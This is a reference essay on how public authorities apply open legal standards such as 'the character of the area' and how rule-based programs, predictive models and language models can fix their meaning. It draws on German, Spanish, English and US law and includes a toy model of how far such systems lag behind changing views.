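# Letting algorithms settle the meaning of open legal standards in public administration

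## What an indeterminate legal concept is, and who decides what it means

An indeterminate legal concept is a term in a legal rule that takes judgement to apply in at least some cases. Examples are "public interest", "danger", "urgency" and "just price". German lawyers call such a term an *unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff* and Spanish lawyers call it a *concepto jurídico indeterminado*. Administrative lawyers in both countries have debated for generations who may decide what these terms mean. Until recently the only candidates were officials and judges. Public authorities now also use software to sort applications, predict outcomes or draft the reasons for a decision, and some of that software may end up determining part of what these terms mean.

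A planning rule might let a local authority refuse permission for a loft extension that would harm "the character of the area". A single rooflight, flush with the back slope and invisible from any street, would clearly do no harm, and a two-storey glass box on top of one cottage in an unbroken thatched row clearly would. But officials could disagree about an ordinary dormer window on the front slope, in a street of twenty houses where four already have one. One might think it fits because the street already has dormers, while another might see sixteen intact roofs and think a fifth dormer would spoil the row. They could disagree even after reading the same provision and walking down the same street, with neither getting any fact wrong.

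The German jurist Walter Jellinek described this pattern in 1913, using a 1908 rule that forbade Gypsies to travel together in "hordes". As García Salgado recounts in *Determinar lo indeterminado*, one traveller is certainly not a horde and fifty certainly are, but the numbers in between are doubtful. A year later, Philipp Heck called the certain part of a concept its core and the doubtful part its halo. An indeterminate concept therefore always has some fixed content, but unlike a determinate one, such as the age of majority, it also has a halo.

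The official's task inside the halo depends on the type of concept. A probabilistic concept, such as "risk", requires an estimate of how likely something is, and later events can give some evidence of whether the estimate was good. An evaluative concept, such as "good design", requires a value judgement, which later events cannot show to be wrong. "The character of the area" is mostly evaluative, though it rests on facts about roofs and streets that anyone can check.

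### Rules, standards and open texture

Legislators could avoid much of the trouble by writing a rule, such as "no dormer higher than 3 metres", which fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as "no unreasonable harm", leaves whoever applies it to work out the content, and legislators have reasons for preferring standards in some fields. Spanish planning law has both. *Normas de aplicación directa y protección del paisaje* (De Vicente González) compares a height limit of 13 metres, measured from the eaves to the pavement, with the duty to make new buildings "harmonise" with historic ones nearby. An official can apply the height limit with a tape measure, but has to use ideas from outside the law about materials, colours and the spacing of windows to apply the duty to harmonise.

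However carefully a drafter chooses the words of a rule, a case nobody foresaw can leave their application unsettled. Philosophers call this feature of ordinary words open texture. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian member of the Vienna Circle who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea in a 1945 paper. His German phrase translates as "porosity of concepts", as Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart*. Waismann was arguing against the theory that a sentence is meaningful only if someone could verify it completely. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, nobody can foresee every situation in which a term might apply, so no set of rules can settle its application in all of them, and complete verification is impossible.

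The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law with the well-known example of a rule reading "No vehicles in the park". Bix (1991) traces the idea from Hart back to Waismann and Wittgenstein. Hart held that a general word has a core of plain meaning, and that many disputes are about how far the word applies beyond that core. A family car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether a child's pedal car is one.

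Ogleznev distinguishes open texture from vagueness by remedy. More accurate rules can cure vagueness, but they cannot cure open texture, which is the standing possibility that vagueness will appear. In the loft case, the authority could publish a guide stating that front dormers are harmful unless a quarter of the street already has them. The guide would settle many applications, but it would not help with one to cover a front slope in mirrored solar film. The distinction matters for automation because the greater precision that software requires removes only vagueness.

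### Whether the condition is met, and what to do then

Under the provision in the loft example, *if* the extension would harm the character of the area, the authority *may* refuse it. The "if" clause contains the indeterminate concept, and the official has to establish whether that condition is met. The word "may" gives the authority discretion, a power to choose between several lawful outcomes. An official who finds harm could still lawfully grant permission, perhaps because the family needs a bedroom for a disabled child.

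English judges sometimes make the same distinction. Ruiz-Tagle (2024), in *From Discretion to Expert Judgement*, cites a case about a local council's duty to house children in need. The duty arises only if certain circumstances exist. Lady Hale described these as "very 'soft' criteria", but held that whether they existed was "a matter of judgment, not discretion". If they did, the council had to provide the accommodation.

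In Spain, the distinction between discretion and indeterminate legal concepts was first used to argue for wider judicial review. In a 1962 lecture in Barcelona, published online as *La lucha contra las inmunidades del poder en el derecho administrativo*, García de Enterría (2020) complained that judges had long declined to examine the substance of any administrative act with an element of discretion in it, and nearly every act had one. He argued that much of what passed for discretion was not discretion at all. A minister with the power to promote civil servants may pick Juan, Pedro or Antonio, and each choice is equally just. But when an official has to say whether a house is a "ruin", it either is or is not, and only one solution is just. Finding that solution is an act of judgement, not of will, so a court can repeat the exercise and correct the result. He pointed out that Spain's Supreme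 Court was already doing this with ruined houses.

### Who has the last word

German courts also start from the position that they have the last word. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees access to the courts against public authorities, and judges take it to require them to review fully both how the authority interpreted the concept and how it applied it to the facts. The teaching notes in Universität Trier's *Unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff* argue, much like García de Enterría, that only one decision can be right, because an innkeeper, for example, is either "reliable" or not.

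The exception is the assessment margin (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which lets an authority judge whether such a concept is met, with courts checking only the limits. Otto Bachof proposed it in 1955 for indeterminate concepts in general, but the courts accepted it only where the statute grants such a margin, expressly or by its structure. Mohr Siebeck's *Unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe und Beurteilungsspielraum*, supplementary material to a textbook, lists the recognised situations: examination marks and similar assessments, appraisals of civil servants, value judgements by certain independent panels, and forecasts and risk assessments. "Danger" and "reliability", the everyday concepts of police and licensing law, are not among them. Even where a margin exists, a court will intervene if the authority misunderstood the concept, started from the wrong facts, ignored generally accepted yardsticks,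 took irrelevant matters into account or broke the rules of procedure.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Constitutional Court, has since limited this exception but left a gap. Its *Decision regarding the judicial review of administrative decisions* (2011), on state aid for investment in manufacturing, requires a statutory basis for any final say by an authority. The gap comes from a 2018 case that Michael Sachs discusses in *Verwaltungsverfahrens- und Personenstandsrecht als Konkretisierungsaufgabe*, edited by Ziekow and Stelkens (2020). An authority had refused a permit for wind turbines because the blades might kill red kites, a protected species, and the lower courts had upheld the refusal without deciding for themselves whether the turbines would breach the ban on killing them. The Constitutional Court accepted the result but for different reasons. It held that where science cannot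 establish the risk, review reaches a "factual limit", and a court needs no statutory authorisation to stop there. The authority can therefore have the last word on a probabilistic concept when science cannot settle the answer.

German law treats a case like the loft example differently. Under *Baugesetzbuch (BauGB) § 34*, a new building in an area that is already built up must fit into the character of its immediate surroundings. The Hamburg Baubehörde's *Bauprüfdienst 2/2001* (2001), guidance from the city's building authority, states that this decision is not discretionary, that an applicant who meets the conditions has a right to build, and that courts review the assessment in full. A German judge who disagrees with the official about the dormer can therefore decide the point. English law leaves far more to the authority. Ruiz-Tagle describes how English planning authorities identify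 the relevant considerations, subject to judicial oversight, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

Spanish judges have also applied García de Enterría's doctrine to planning, though not consistently. De Vicente González quotes a Cantabrian court that treated the duty to harmonise as a search for the only just solution, subject to final control by the courts. But the Supreme Court, in a case about the harmony of a landscape, conceded that "a percentage of discretion" often enters because of the uncertain zone between the clear cases. García de Enterría had made a similar concession in a footnote to the lecture, where he accepted that an authority needs a margin of appreciation in the halo of a concept and insisted only that the margin concerns knowledge and not will. The legislator sometimes sets the margin as a number. Under the Spanish expropriation law of the time, a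 court could revise the authority's "just price" only if the owner's loss exceeded one sixth.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) gave judges the final say on what statutes mean, ending the forty-year-old *Chevron* practice of deferring to an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the single best reading. They may still conclude that Congress gave the agency discretion, for instance through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then enforces the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned its way to its decision.

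### Discretion under another name?

Many lawyers have never accepted the idea of a single just solution. García Salgado objects that an authority has only two options because the question requires a yes or no, which does not show that the statute permits only one of those answers. Defenders of the doctrine argue that a legal concept means something and not just anything. García Salgado agrees, but replies that it can still mean many things. In the halo, then, the statute can permit either answer, which is the third option that the doctrine rules out.

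Rodríguez de Santiago (2015), in *Normas de conducta y normas de control*, goes further and builds on the work of Mariano Bacigalupo. On this view, legislators who use an indeterminate concept leave the rule's condition unfinished, and the authority completes it with its own criteria. If a planning authority must protect land with "agricultural value" and it is unclear whether a field qualifies, the official has to supply the missing test before applying it. Supplying that test is an exercise of discretion, even if textbooks call it something else. A judge can therefore order the right result when the law fully determines the decision, but when the authority has completed the test itself, the judge can only strike down a bad decision, not replace it.

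The theory has had German supporters as well. Carl Hermann Ule argued in 1955 that a concept with an evaluative element can have several defensible applications, and that a court should accept any of them. Schulz, in *Beurteilungsspielräume als Wissensproblem*, suggests a narrower test, which recognises an assessment margin only where the legislator made a term vague on purpose, intending more than one result to count as correct. Ruiz-Tagle criticises from the opposite side, arguing that most of what English lawyers call discretion is expert judgement under legal standards, and that talk of free choice hides the reasoning officials have to do.

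García Salgado seems right about the logic. The two officials looking at the front dormer can disagree without either of them being wrong. De Vicente González quotes Spain's Constitutional Court calling landscape "a way of looking", different in each age and culture, and it is hard to see how that could yield one just answer for every roof. Still, García de Enterría's practical aim doesn't depend on his premise. A legal system can let judges correct officials on contested values even if the judges aren't discovering a fact, because somebody has to have the last word and there may be good reasons for it to be a court.

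The labels can also do harm. García Salgado reports a Spanish Supreme Court judgment of December 2000 that excused an authority from giving reasons because it was applying an indeterminate concept, although Spanish law requires reasons for discretionary decisions. The doctrine was designed to bring officials under control, but here it helped an authority avoid control. The same could happen with software. If the dormer question has one right answer, the only issue is the software's accuracy, but if several answers are lawful, it is fair to ask who chose among them and on what authority.

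### What software can do with the loft extension

Three kinds of system matter here, and each would take the meaning of "character" from a different source. With programmed rules, people have written every condition and threshold, so the meaning comes from whoever wrote "flag any front dormer wider than half the roof". A predictive model estimates an outcome from patterns in past cases. It might give a 70 per cent chance that officials would refuse this dormer, and the meaning comes from earlier officials' decisions, good or bad. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and drafts documents. Given the plans and the local policy, it can write a fluent paragraph on why the dormer would harm the street. That paragraph would draw on the training text, the documents supplied and the wording of the request, in proportions that are hard to establish.

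Any of these can play a larger or smaller part. A system may only prepare the file, by checking that the drawings are complete or collecting earlier decisions. It may instead recommend an outcome, which an official accepts, changes or rejects. Under full automation, the system issues the decision without an official taking part in the individual case. Some statutes forbid this where judgement is needed.

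German planning disputes suggest that a tool can affect the meaning of an open legal concept even if it only prepares the file. In a case that reached the Bavarian appeal court, the VGH München's *Urteil v. 18.12.2025* (2025), a municipality had withheld its consent to a building because the footprint did not fit the surroundings. Much of the argument was about which buildings the surroundings included. The lower court had counted a reference building across the street, and the municipality said that it did not belong. According to the VG München's *Einfügen in die Eigenart der näheren Umgebung* (2024), a ruling by Munich's administrative court, this depends on the visual impression on the spot, particularly whether the plots visibly shape one another. A tool that prepares the file by listing every roof within 100 metres replaces that visual impression with a radius. An official who works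 from the list may assess a dormer carefully without noticing that the radius has already fixed part of the concept's meaning. Full automation, on the other hand, can be harmless. A program that rejects a 3.4-metre dormer under a 3-metre limit adds nothing to the rule, because the legislator had already fixed its content.

So neither a system's role nor its type settles when helping to apply a concept becomes determining what it means. The question hardly arises in clear cases, since any competent official or machine would reach the same result. It arises in the halo of uncertain cases, where one official's view of a dormer leaves a colleague free to see the next one differently, while a system may repeat the same choice in every similar street.

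With a concept like character, the repetition also changes what later decision-makers see. In *Fallbeispiele Bauturbo*, the municipality of Zeuthen, near Berlin, reproduces advice from the state planning ministry that buildings approved as exceptions can, once built, shape the character of the surroundings and so change the standard for later projects. After a few years, a tool that leans slightly towards approving front dormers would be assessing streets full of them, and it would then be correct to say that another one does not harm the street's character.

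## Why laws use open standards, and how their meaning changes

A tool can shift the meaning of "character of the area" only because the legislator left the term open. H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons for open terms in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result they have not settled everything they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park were thinking of cars and motorcycles, and had decided that keeping those out for the sake of quiet mattered more than convenience. They had not thought about a child's electric toy car, so they had never decided whether quiet also matters more than the child's fun. More information about toy cars cannot settle that question, so someone has to choose when the case comes up.

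Later writers put more weight on the legislature's deliberate choice of open terms. *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas* (Krištofík, 2024) collects several of their accounts. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the precise function of an open term is to make the official exercise a value judgement. David Lanius describes the use of such terms as a transfer of power from the legislature to whoever applies the law. Scott Soames points out that officials and judges know the particular case, which the legislator cannot, and can make the term more precise one decision at a time.

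Legislators also leave terms open because they disagree. A coalition split over whether to protect old roofs or allow more bedrooms can still vote for "no unreasonable harm" and leave planning officers to settle the dispute. Krištofík mentions political agreement only in a footnote, but it may be the hardest reason for software to handle, because the legislators never made a decision for a programmer to find.

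Open standards also allow for local variation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted England's seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, although the book circulated freely in most other member states. The Court reasoned that views of what morals require vary with place and time. A single definition of "morals" for all of Europe would have fitted few countries well. The character of a street varies even within a country, so a single national definition of it would fit few streets.

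### The cost of deciding in advance

An open term also saves drafting work. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, set out the trade-off in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). Lawmakers who write a rule have to work out its content before anyone acts, which makes the rule expensive to write. If they write a standard instead, other people have to do that work each time the standard applies. A homeowner, for example, may pay an architect to guess what the council will think. Which form is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the question comes up.

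Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. The standard is cheaper until the 20th case, when both have cost 120, and the rule is cheaper after that. After 100 cases, the rule has cost 200 and the standard 520. So a council that sees hundreds of rear dormers a year should probably set a numerical limit for them, but it should not write a rule for mirrored roofs if it sees only one a decade.

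This comparison assumes that the rule stays suitable. If tastes or technology change and the council has to rewrite it, the council spends the 100 again, while the wording of the standard can stay the same. Each version of the rule is then worth writing only if it covers more than 25 cases before it is replaced (100 + *n* against 5*n*). In a field with few cases and fast change, every version may need replacing before it reaches that number.

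### Reactors and families

Nuclear licensing is such a field. Section 7 of the German Atomic Energy Act let the authorities license an installation only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. An administrative court hearing a challenge to the permit doubted that Parliament could leave so much to such an open phrase, and it referred the question to a higher court.

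In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause. Parliament could have written a fixed safety level into the Act, but the judges thought this would hinder both technical development and the protection of the public. Under the open phrase, the required precautions would become stricter as knowledge advanced, so the same design could pass in one decade and fail in the next even though the wording had not changed. The judges added that if scientists considered a precaution necessary and engineers could not yet build it, the authority had to refuse the licence.

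German lawyers call this the "dynamic" protection of fundamental rights. Schulz notes that it has also become a reason for recognising an assessment margin in confusing and fast-changing fields such as nuclear law. The openness that keeps the law up to date therefore also shifts power towards the authority.

Hwang (2011), in *Der „unbestimmte Rechtsbegriff“ als Rechtsbegriff*, objects to how far that has gone. Some German writers treat terms of this sort as sluices through which technical standards flow into the law. Hwang argues that because scientific knowledge is provisional, an expert authority often cannot show that its reading is the correct one, so the legislature has to set the limits within which experts decide. Hwang even argues that such a term must stay open in content to keep binding the authority. If "existing knowledge" simply meant whatever was in the ministry's technical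 manual, for example, the ministry could never breach the clause, because it writes the manual. The same would be true if the ministry treated the output of its own software as the meaning of the clause.

Social attitudes can change how a term is applied as much as science can. The European Court of Human Rights treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument", which judges read in the light of present-day conditions. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation, and Krištofík gives the rights of same-sex couples as an example. In 2001 the Court still held that a lasting relationship between two men was not "family life" under Article 8. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), with the words "family life" unchanged, it held that a same-sex couple in a stable partnership did have a family life, citing a rapid change in attitudes and the many states that had begun to recognise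 such couples in law. It did not require states to let same-sex couples marry.

### The freezing argument

Cases like these are the basis of an argument against handing open standards to machines. Krištofík gives a version of it under the name "algorithmic staleness", and cites Kevin Ongenae's remark that if law is a living thing, AI might kill it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

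1. Legislators use open standards so that the law can keep up with present conditions.
2. A system built on past decisions reproduces the conditions of the past.
3. So an authority that hands a standard to such a system defeats the purpose of the standard.

Some standards exist to keep up with present conditions, but others exist because the question they cover arises too rarely to justify the expense of writing a rule. Some judges also deny that a law's meaning should change at all. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Loper Bright* that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted it. Even judges who hold this view, however, must consider present conditions when they apply the law. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), a dispute about whether stock options counted as "money" under a railroad tax law from the 1930s, the same court explained that "money" in that law always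 means a medium of exchange, but what serves as a medium of exchange may depend on the facts of the day. A system that relies only on ten-year-old information can therefore make mistakes whether the law's meaning is fixed or changes over time.

Whether a system reproduces past decisions depends on what its data record. For a probabilistic concept, such as the risk that a wind turbine will kill red kites, the data can come from outside the authority. Researchers can count dead kites whatever officials believe, and a model trained on the counts can show that the officials were wrong. But if the authority refuses every turbine near a nest, there are no deaths to count. For an evaluative concept, such as harm to a street's character, the only evidence of what now counts as harm is what people decide and say, so there is no independent evidence to correct a model trained on old decisions.

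An authority can shorten the delay by retraining its system every year, provided that the new decisions come from people who looked at the street and made up their own minds. If officials mostly accept what the system recommends, retraining feeds the system its own earlier output.

An authority can also give a language model new guidance and judgments at the time of a decision, without retraining it, so the 2010 ruling on family life would be available the next day. This works once someone has written the change down. But the day before the ruling, the Court's own case law still supported the opposite conclusion. A search would have found both the national partnership laws that the judges relied on and the 2001 decision, and someone still had to decide that the laws now outweighed that decision.

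The freezing argument looks even weaker when algorithms are compared with people. Waldron thinks people apply open terms by comparing new cases with paradigm cases, and Krištofík concedes that machine learning does something similar. Precedent can also make human judges very slow to update a term's meaning. In 1950 the English Court of Appeal held that a man who had lived with a tenant without marrying her was not a member of her "family", and so could not take over the tenancy. Twenty-five years later, in *Dyson Holdings v. Fox* (1975), the same court held that a woman who had lived with a tenant for 21 years was a member of his family, because the ordinary use of the word had changed. Still, the judges in 1975 could notice that the earlier decision no longer matched how people spoke and give this as their reason for not following it. A model trained only on the earlier decisions would have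 had no evidence of the change.

Krištofík's conclusion that machine learning rules out evolutive interpretation holds only if the system decides solely from earlier decisions and nobody is free to depart from its results. Other systems freeze a standard's meaning to varying degrees, and the fair comparison is between how far they lag behind changes in meaning and how far officials do. Krištofík also argues that legislators who use open terms want a human being to make the value judgement. That argument does not depend on the technology, so newer data would not answer it.

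### A toy model of the lag

How far a system falls behind depends heavily on how often officials copy it. A toy model of an invented council, made for this reference, shows why. Suppose the share of ordinary front dormers that people in a town find acceptable rises by *g* percentage points a year. The council keeps retraining its system on decisions that are on average *k* years old. Officials copy the system in a share *a* of new cases and decide the rest themselves. Suppose also that the decisions they make themselves match current views.

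Call the system's lag behind current views *L*. Views have moved by *g·k* points since the average training decision, so every training decision is out of date by about that much. The copied ones are further behind, because the system already had a lag when officials copied it. Averaging over all the training decisions gives *L = g·k + a·L*, and therefore

*L = g·k / (1 − a)*.

With views moving by 2 points a year, the steady lag comes out as follows.

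| Share of decisions copied | Training data 5 years old | Training data 1 year old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 50 points | 10 points |

A lag of 50 points at 2 points a year means that the system is applying the views of 25 years ago. The lag takes a long time to grow that large. If all the training data are exactly five years old and officials copy 80% of the time from the start, the lag is 10 points at launch, 18 after five years, about 24 after ten and about 34 after twenty. An evaluation in the first year would therefore find nothing alarming. The table also shows that retraining on data one year old instead of five is a large improvement, but if officials copy 80% of the time, the lag is still 10 points, the same as the council would have had with the older data and no copying.

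The assumption about uncopied decisions is optimistic, because officials who follow old precedents, or who see the recommendation before they disagree with it, will be somewhat out of date themselves. If their decisions trail current views by *h* points, the system's lag also grows by *h*. Other simplifications make the result too pessimistic. Tastes do not drift in one direction forever, and after a single jump the system would eventually catch up. Officials may also depart from the system where it is most out of date, and then frequent copying in easy cases does little harm. The rate of copying in disputed cases therefore matters most, and one purpose of continuous human review is to keep it low.

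### Would cheap prediction end the choice?

Some legal scholars expect computing to remove the need for open standards. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will state their goals and machines will translate them into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every situation. When somebody faces a legal choice, the machine will send them the command that fits, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A homeowner would not have to judge the character of the area, because an app would report that a front dormer at this address may be 1.9 metres wide. The command would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the case as a standard. In Kaplow's terms, the costs of writing a detailed rule and of applying a standard would both fall so far that nobody would need to trade one against the other.

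Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues instead that the same trend makes standards more attractive. The main drawback of a standard is that people cannot tell how it will apply to them. Better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty, while the standard can still develop with new facts. With the invented figures from above, if software cuts the cost of applying the standard from 5 to 2 per case, the rule becomes cheaper overall after 80 cases instead of 20. This forecast seems safer than Casey and Niblett's, since it requires only that prediction gets cheaper, while theirs also requires lawmakers who can state what they want.

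That is Hart's second problem, and easier prediction does not solve it. A system whose only goal is to avoid harm to the street's character would refuse every front dormer that might harm it, and one whose only goal is more bedrooms would approve them all. Lawmakers would have to say how much harm to a roofline they would accept for one more bedroom. Making them say so might be healthy, but if they wrote "no unreasonable harm" because they could not agree, the likely result is deadlock.

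Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The death of law?*, object to personalised norms on rule-of-law grounds. They accept that such norms offer some benefits, but only where these are compatible with the agency that the law ought to leave to individuals. On the Oxford Law Blogs, Endicott argues more bluntly that if each of us had our own law, we would have no law in the sense of general norms of a political community, except perhaps one norm giving force to the machine's commands. The objection has less force for planning permission than for speed limits, because a planning decision already concerns one house. But neighbours can now read the policy on character and argue about what it means, which they could hardly do with a catalogue of millions of commands.

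People would also adapt to the commands. Kominers (2020) points out in *To Thine Own Self Be True?* that people subject to regulation change their behaviour to get the outcomes they prefer, and will still do so under personalised law. For example, if a developer learns that the system becomes more lenient once five of the twenty roofs in a street have dormers, the developer has a reason to build the fifth.

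The freezing problem also arises here. Casey and Niblett expect the law to adapt "without further legislative or judicial action". That is at least conceivable for road safety, because crashes supply new data whatever the courts do. But if a system learns about the character of a street from decisions, and nobody decides independently, the share copied in the toy model is 100% and the formula has no finite answer. The system would keep applying the views it started with, and the lag would grow every year.

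*VERDICT* (2026) describes a system for predicting court judgments that uses a more modest version of micro-directives. The system keeps an archive of standards drawn from past cases and distils them into more precise directives, which it updates over time. It can follow changes in the law as long as courts keep deciding cases themselves, because it draws its standards from their judgments. A planning department that replaced its officers' judgement with micro-directives would stop producing the human decisions that such a system needs to stay current.

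## Filling in a standard by programmed rules or statistical prediction

A council that wants software to help it apply "the character of the area" can have people write the test condition by condition, or use a statistical model to derive one from past cases. Written rules are easier to start with, because anyone who can read the code can see where it gives the standard its meaning.

### Turning the dormer standard into code

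Suppose the council hires a programmer to write software that flags harmful front dormers. A computer cannot measure harm to character directly, so the programmer looks for measurable things that tend to go with it. These might include the share of houses in the street that already have a front dormer and the width of the new dormer compared with the roof. Neither measure reflects whether the dormer lines up with the windows below it, or whether the builder will clad it in lead or white plastic.

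Even a simple percentage depends on which houses the programmer counts. Four of the twenty houses in the street have front dormers, which is 20 per cent. But if the applicant's house stands in a terrace of eight that contains three of those dormers, the share in the terrace is 37.5 per cent. Software that reports harm whenever the share is below 25 per cent would flag the proposed dormer if it counted the street and pass it if it counted the terrace. The statute refers to an "area" and does not specify which of the two to count. The 25 per cent threshold is not in the statute either, and a programmer who chose 15 per cent would have passed the dormer on either count.

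A programmer who uses two tests to stand in for the standard also has to decide how to combine them. Software that flags a dormer for failing either test is stricter than software that flags it only for failing both, so the programmer is deciding how much harm the council will tolerate.

The programmer must then decide what happens when the software has no answer, perhaps because a tree hides half the roofs in the photographs. The software can treat the gap as harm, treat it as no harm, or send the file to an officer. This default can decide many cases. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, describes how Indiana set out in 2006 to automate eligibility checks for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system treated any departure from its application process, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as an active refusal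 to cooperate, which led directly to a denial.

Some open terms cannot be handled this way. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from inside the country if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislator deliberately gave no list of such circumstances, so that the phrase could cover unforeseen situations. Software would need a list, or at least a set of data points that indicate an exception. Smuha points out that this could include only what the software's makers were able and willing to anticipate. The software would therefore be less likely to recognise a migrant's situation the more exceptional it was.

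Officers also make such choices, often without noticing. An officer who looks up and down the street has decided which houses to count. Writing the choice into code at least forces somebody to make it explicit, and residents can argue about a figure of 25 per cent more easily than about an officer's impression. But the programmer has then made a planning policy decision, and may have thought of it as a technical detail.

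This problem doesn't arise with a program that only enforces a height limit. In *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones Públicas*, the Oviedo law professor Huergo Lora (2024) distinguishes such programs from those that fill in a standard by asking whether the authority needs to mention the software to justify its decision. If the council refuses a dormer for being too high, a court can compare its height with the limit without knowing that a program was involved. But if the council refuses it because only 20 per cent of the street has one, the court needs to know where the 25 per cent threshold came from.

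### A program that keeps the question open

Programmers who translate law into code have often bypassed or reworded its open terms. When Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986, they bypassed phrases such as "without undue delay". Another project reworded the term "business" when it translated one of Singapore's conduct rules for lawyers into code. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), computer scientists and lawyers in Madrid, tried instead to adapt the program to the law. Their system, s(LAW), can represent a term without deciding what it means.

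They tested it on admissions to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. When a school has more applicants than places, the rules award points for things like having a sibling there or living in the school's district. Each school may also give a few points for circumstances it chooses. District boundaries normally determine whether a family lives close enough, except in cases of *force majeure*, such as a storm that makes a school unusable. The rules do not define those cases in advance.

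For *force majeure*, the programmers wrote two rules. One lets the program assume *force majeure* unless it can establish the opposite, and the other does the reverse. Both assumptions are consistent with the rest of the program, so it can reach a conclusion under each. A similar pair of rules covers the school's discretion, with one solution in which the school applies its own extra criterion and another in which it does not. The program handles missing documents the same way.

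The third of the six test students comes from a large family and has the required English certificate, but lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. The program reports that this student may get a place and prints its reasons, including that it assumed *force majeure*. When the researchers rule out *force majeure*, the program finds no way to admit the student. The fourth student's papers are incomplete, and the program finds one set of assumptions under which the student gets in and another under which they don't.

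The program leaves people to decide whether a particular storm counts and whether the school should use its extra criterion, but it settles other questions. The fifth student gets a place because the school favours foreign pupils, while the sixth is turned down because a preference for one ethnic group is racial discrimination. Arias and colleagues had entered as facts that both preferences promote diversity and that the second discriminates by race, rather than having the program work this out. Their code lists sex, race and religion as forbidden grounds, but not nationality. It therefore permits the preference for foreign pupils, which may well be lawful but which a lawyer could contest.

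The prototype is also much simpler than the real procedure. It checks whether a student meets certain conditions but does not add up points, which the researchers left for later work. The number of solutions could also grow quickly, because each independent open question can double it, so ten could give 1,024 combinations. For the dormer, the result would say only that the council may refuse permission if the dormer harms the character of the area and may not refuse it otherwise. Still, an officer who reads that will not mistake an assumption for a finding, as could happen with a program that returns "harm: yes".

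### When a formula replaces discretion

Fixed thresholds cause a further legal problem where the statute gives the authority discretion. In English law, an authority fetters its discretion when it follows a fixed policy without considering the individual case. The leading case is *British Oxygen*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board of Trade could award investment grants, and its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges held that anyone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application, but they let the policy stand because an authority may have a precise rule as long as it will listen to someone with something new to say.

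Under *British Oxygen*, an authority may apply a rule as precise as a £25 limit, which would take one line of code, as long as someone still listens to applicants. The Barcelona law professor Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, cites the English scholar Paul Craig for the point that the law also presumes an authority will follow its own policy, and expects good reasons when it does not. That presumption favours consistent software. Craig is concerned about authorities that rely on an algorithm exclusively or without thinking, since such systems are designed to produce uniform results.

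In the loft example, the family might write that they need the bedroom for a disabled child. The council has plainly fettered its discretion if it sends an automatic refusal without anyone reading the letter, but not if an officer reads it and can grant permission despite the flag. The case is harder if the officer must write a page of reasons to override the software but can accept its answer with one click. Smuha notes that such extra steps can deter corrupt or unlawful departures from the rules, but they deter justified ones too.

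Legislators have tried to get around the problem with internal guidelines. A bill that reached the Estonian parliament in 2022 would have let authorities automate a discretionary decision if a guideline could adequately specify how to use the discretion. Ivo Pilving, whom Ponce Solé cites, objects that the machine's answer can then only be provisional. The authority must be able to depart from that answer, and must do so when fairness requires it in circumstances that the guideline's drafters had not considered. A provisional answer that somebody has to check is a recommendation, so meeting the bill's condition would not fully automate the decision.

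Officials can refuse to listen to people even when no software is involved. In the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, people at the tax authority chose to read the law as "all or nothing". Parents who had acted in good faith but could not document part of their costs had to repay the allowance for the whole year. Software makes such rigidity cheaper and faster to apply.

Spanish lawyers have hardly discussed fettering. Ponce Solé suggests that this is because, after a history of authoritarian government, they came to see discretion as something to reduce. The nearest Spanish parallel he finds is the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 28 de octubre de 2015* (2015), in which the Supreme Court annulled part of a royal decree on medicine prices. The statute required an interministerial commission to set prices by objective criteria and to give reasons. The commission could modify a price if there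 was a change in economic, technical or health circumstances, or in the assessment of the medicine's therapeutic value. The decree added that, for certain medicines, if the health ministry learned that one was on sale more cheaply anywhere in the European Union, the commission had to make the lowest such price the new Spanish maximum.

Farmaindustria, the drug industry's association, challenged the shortcut and won. The judges objected to moving a foreign price "arithmetically" into the Spanish system without considering income per head, the features of each country's public health service or changes in exchange rates. A single factor could decide the price only if the statute provided for it, and the statute did not mention this one.

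The judgment is a fairly narrow precedent against automation, because no software was involved and the main fault was that the government had gone beyond its statute. Parliament could have enacted the same formula. But that fault also poses a problem for software. The decree had gone through an impact report, consultation and an opinion from the Council of State, Spain's highest advisory body, and the court rejected Farmaindustria's complaints about that procedure. If a formula adopted that carefully cannot replace a judgement that the statute requires, a programmer's threshold can hardly do so.

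### Are public algorithms regulations?

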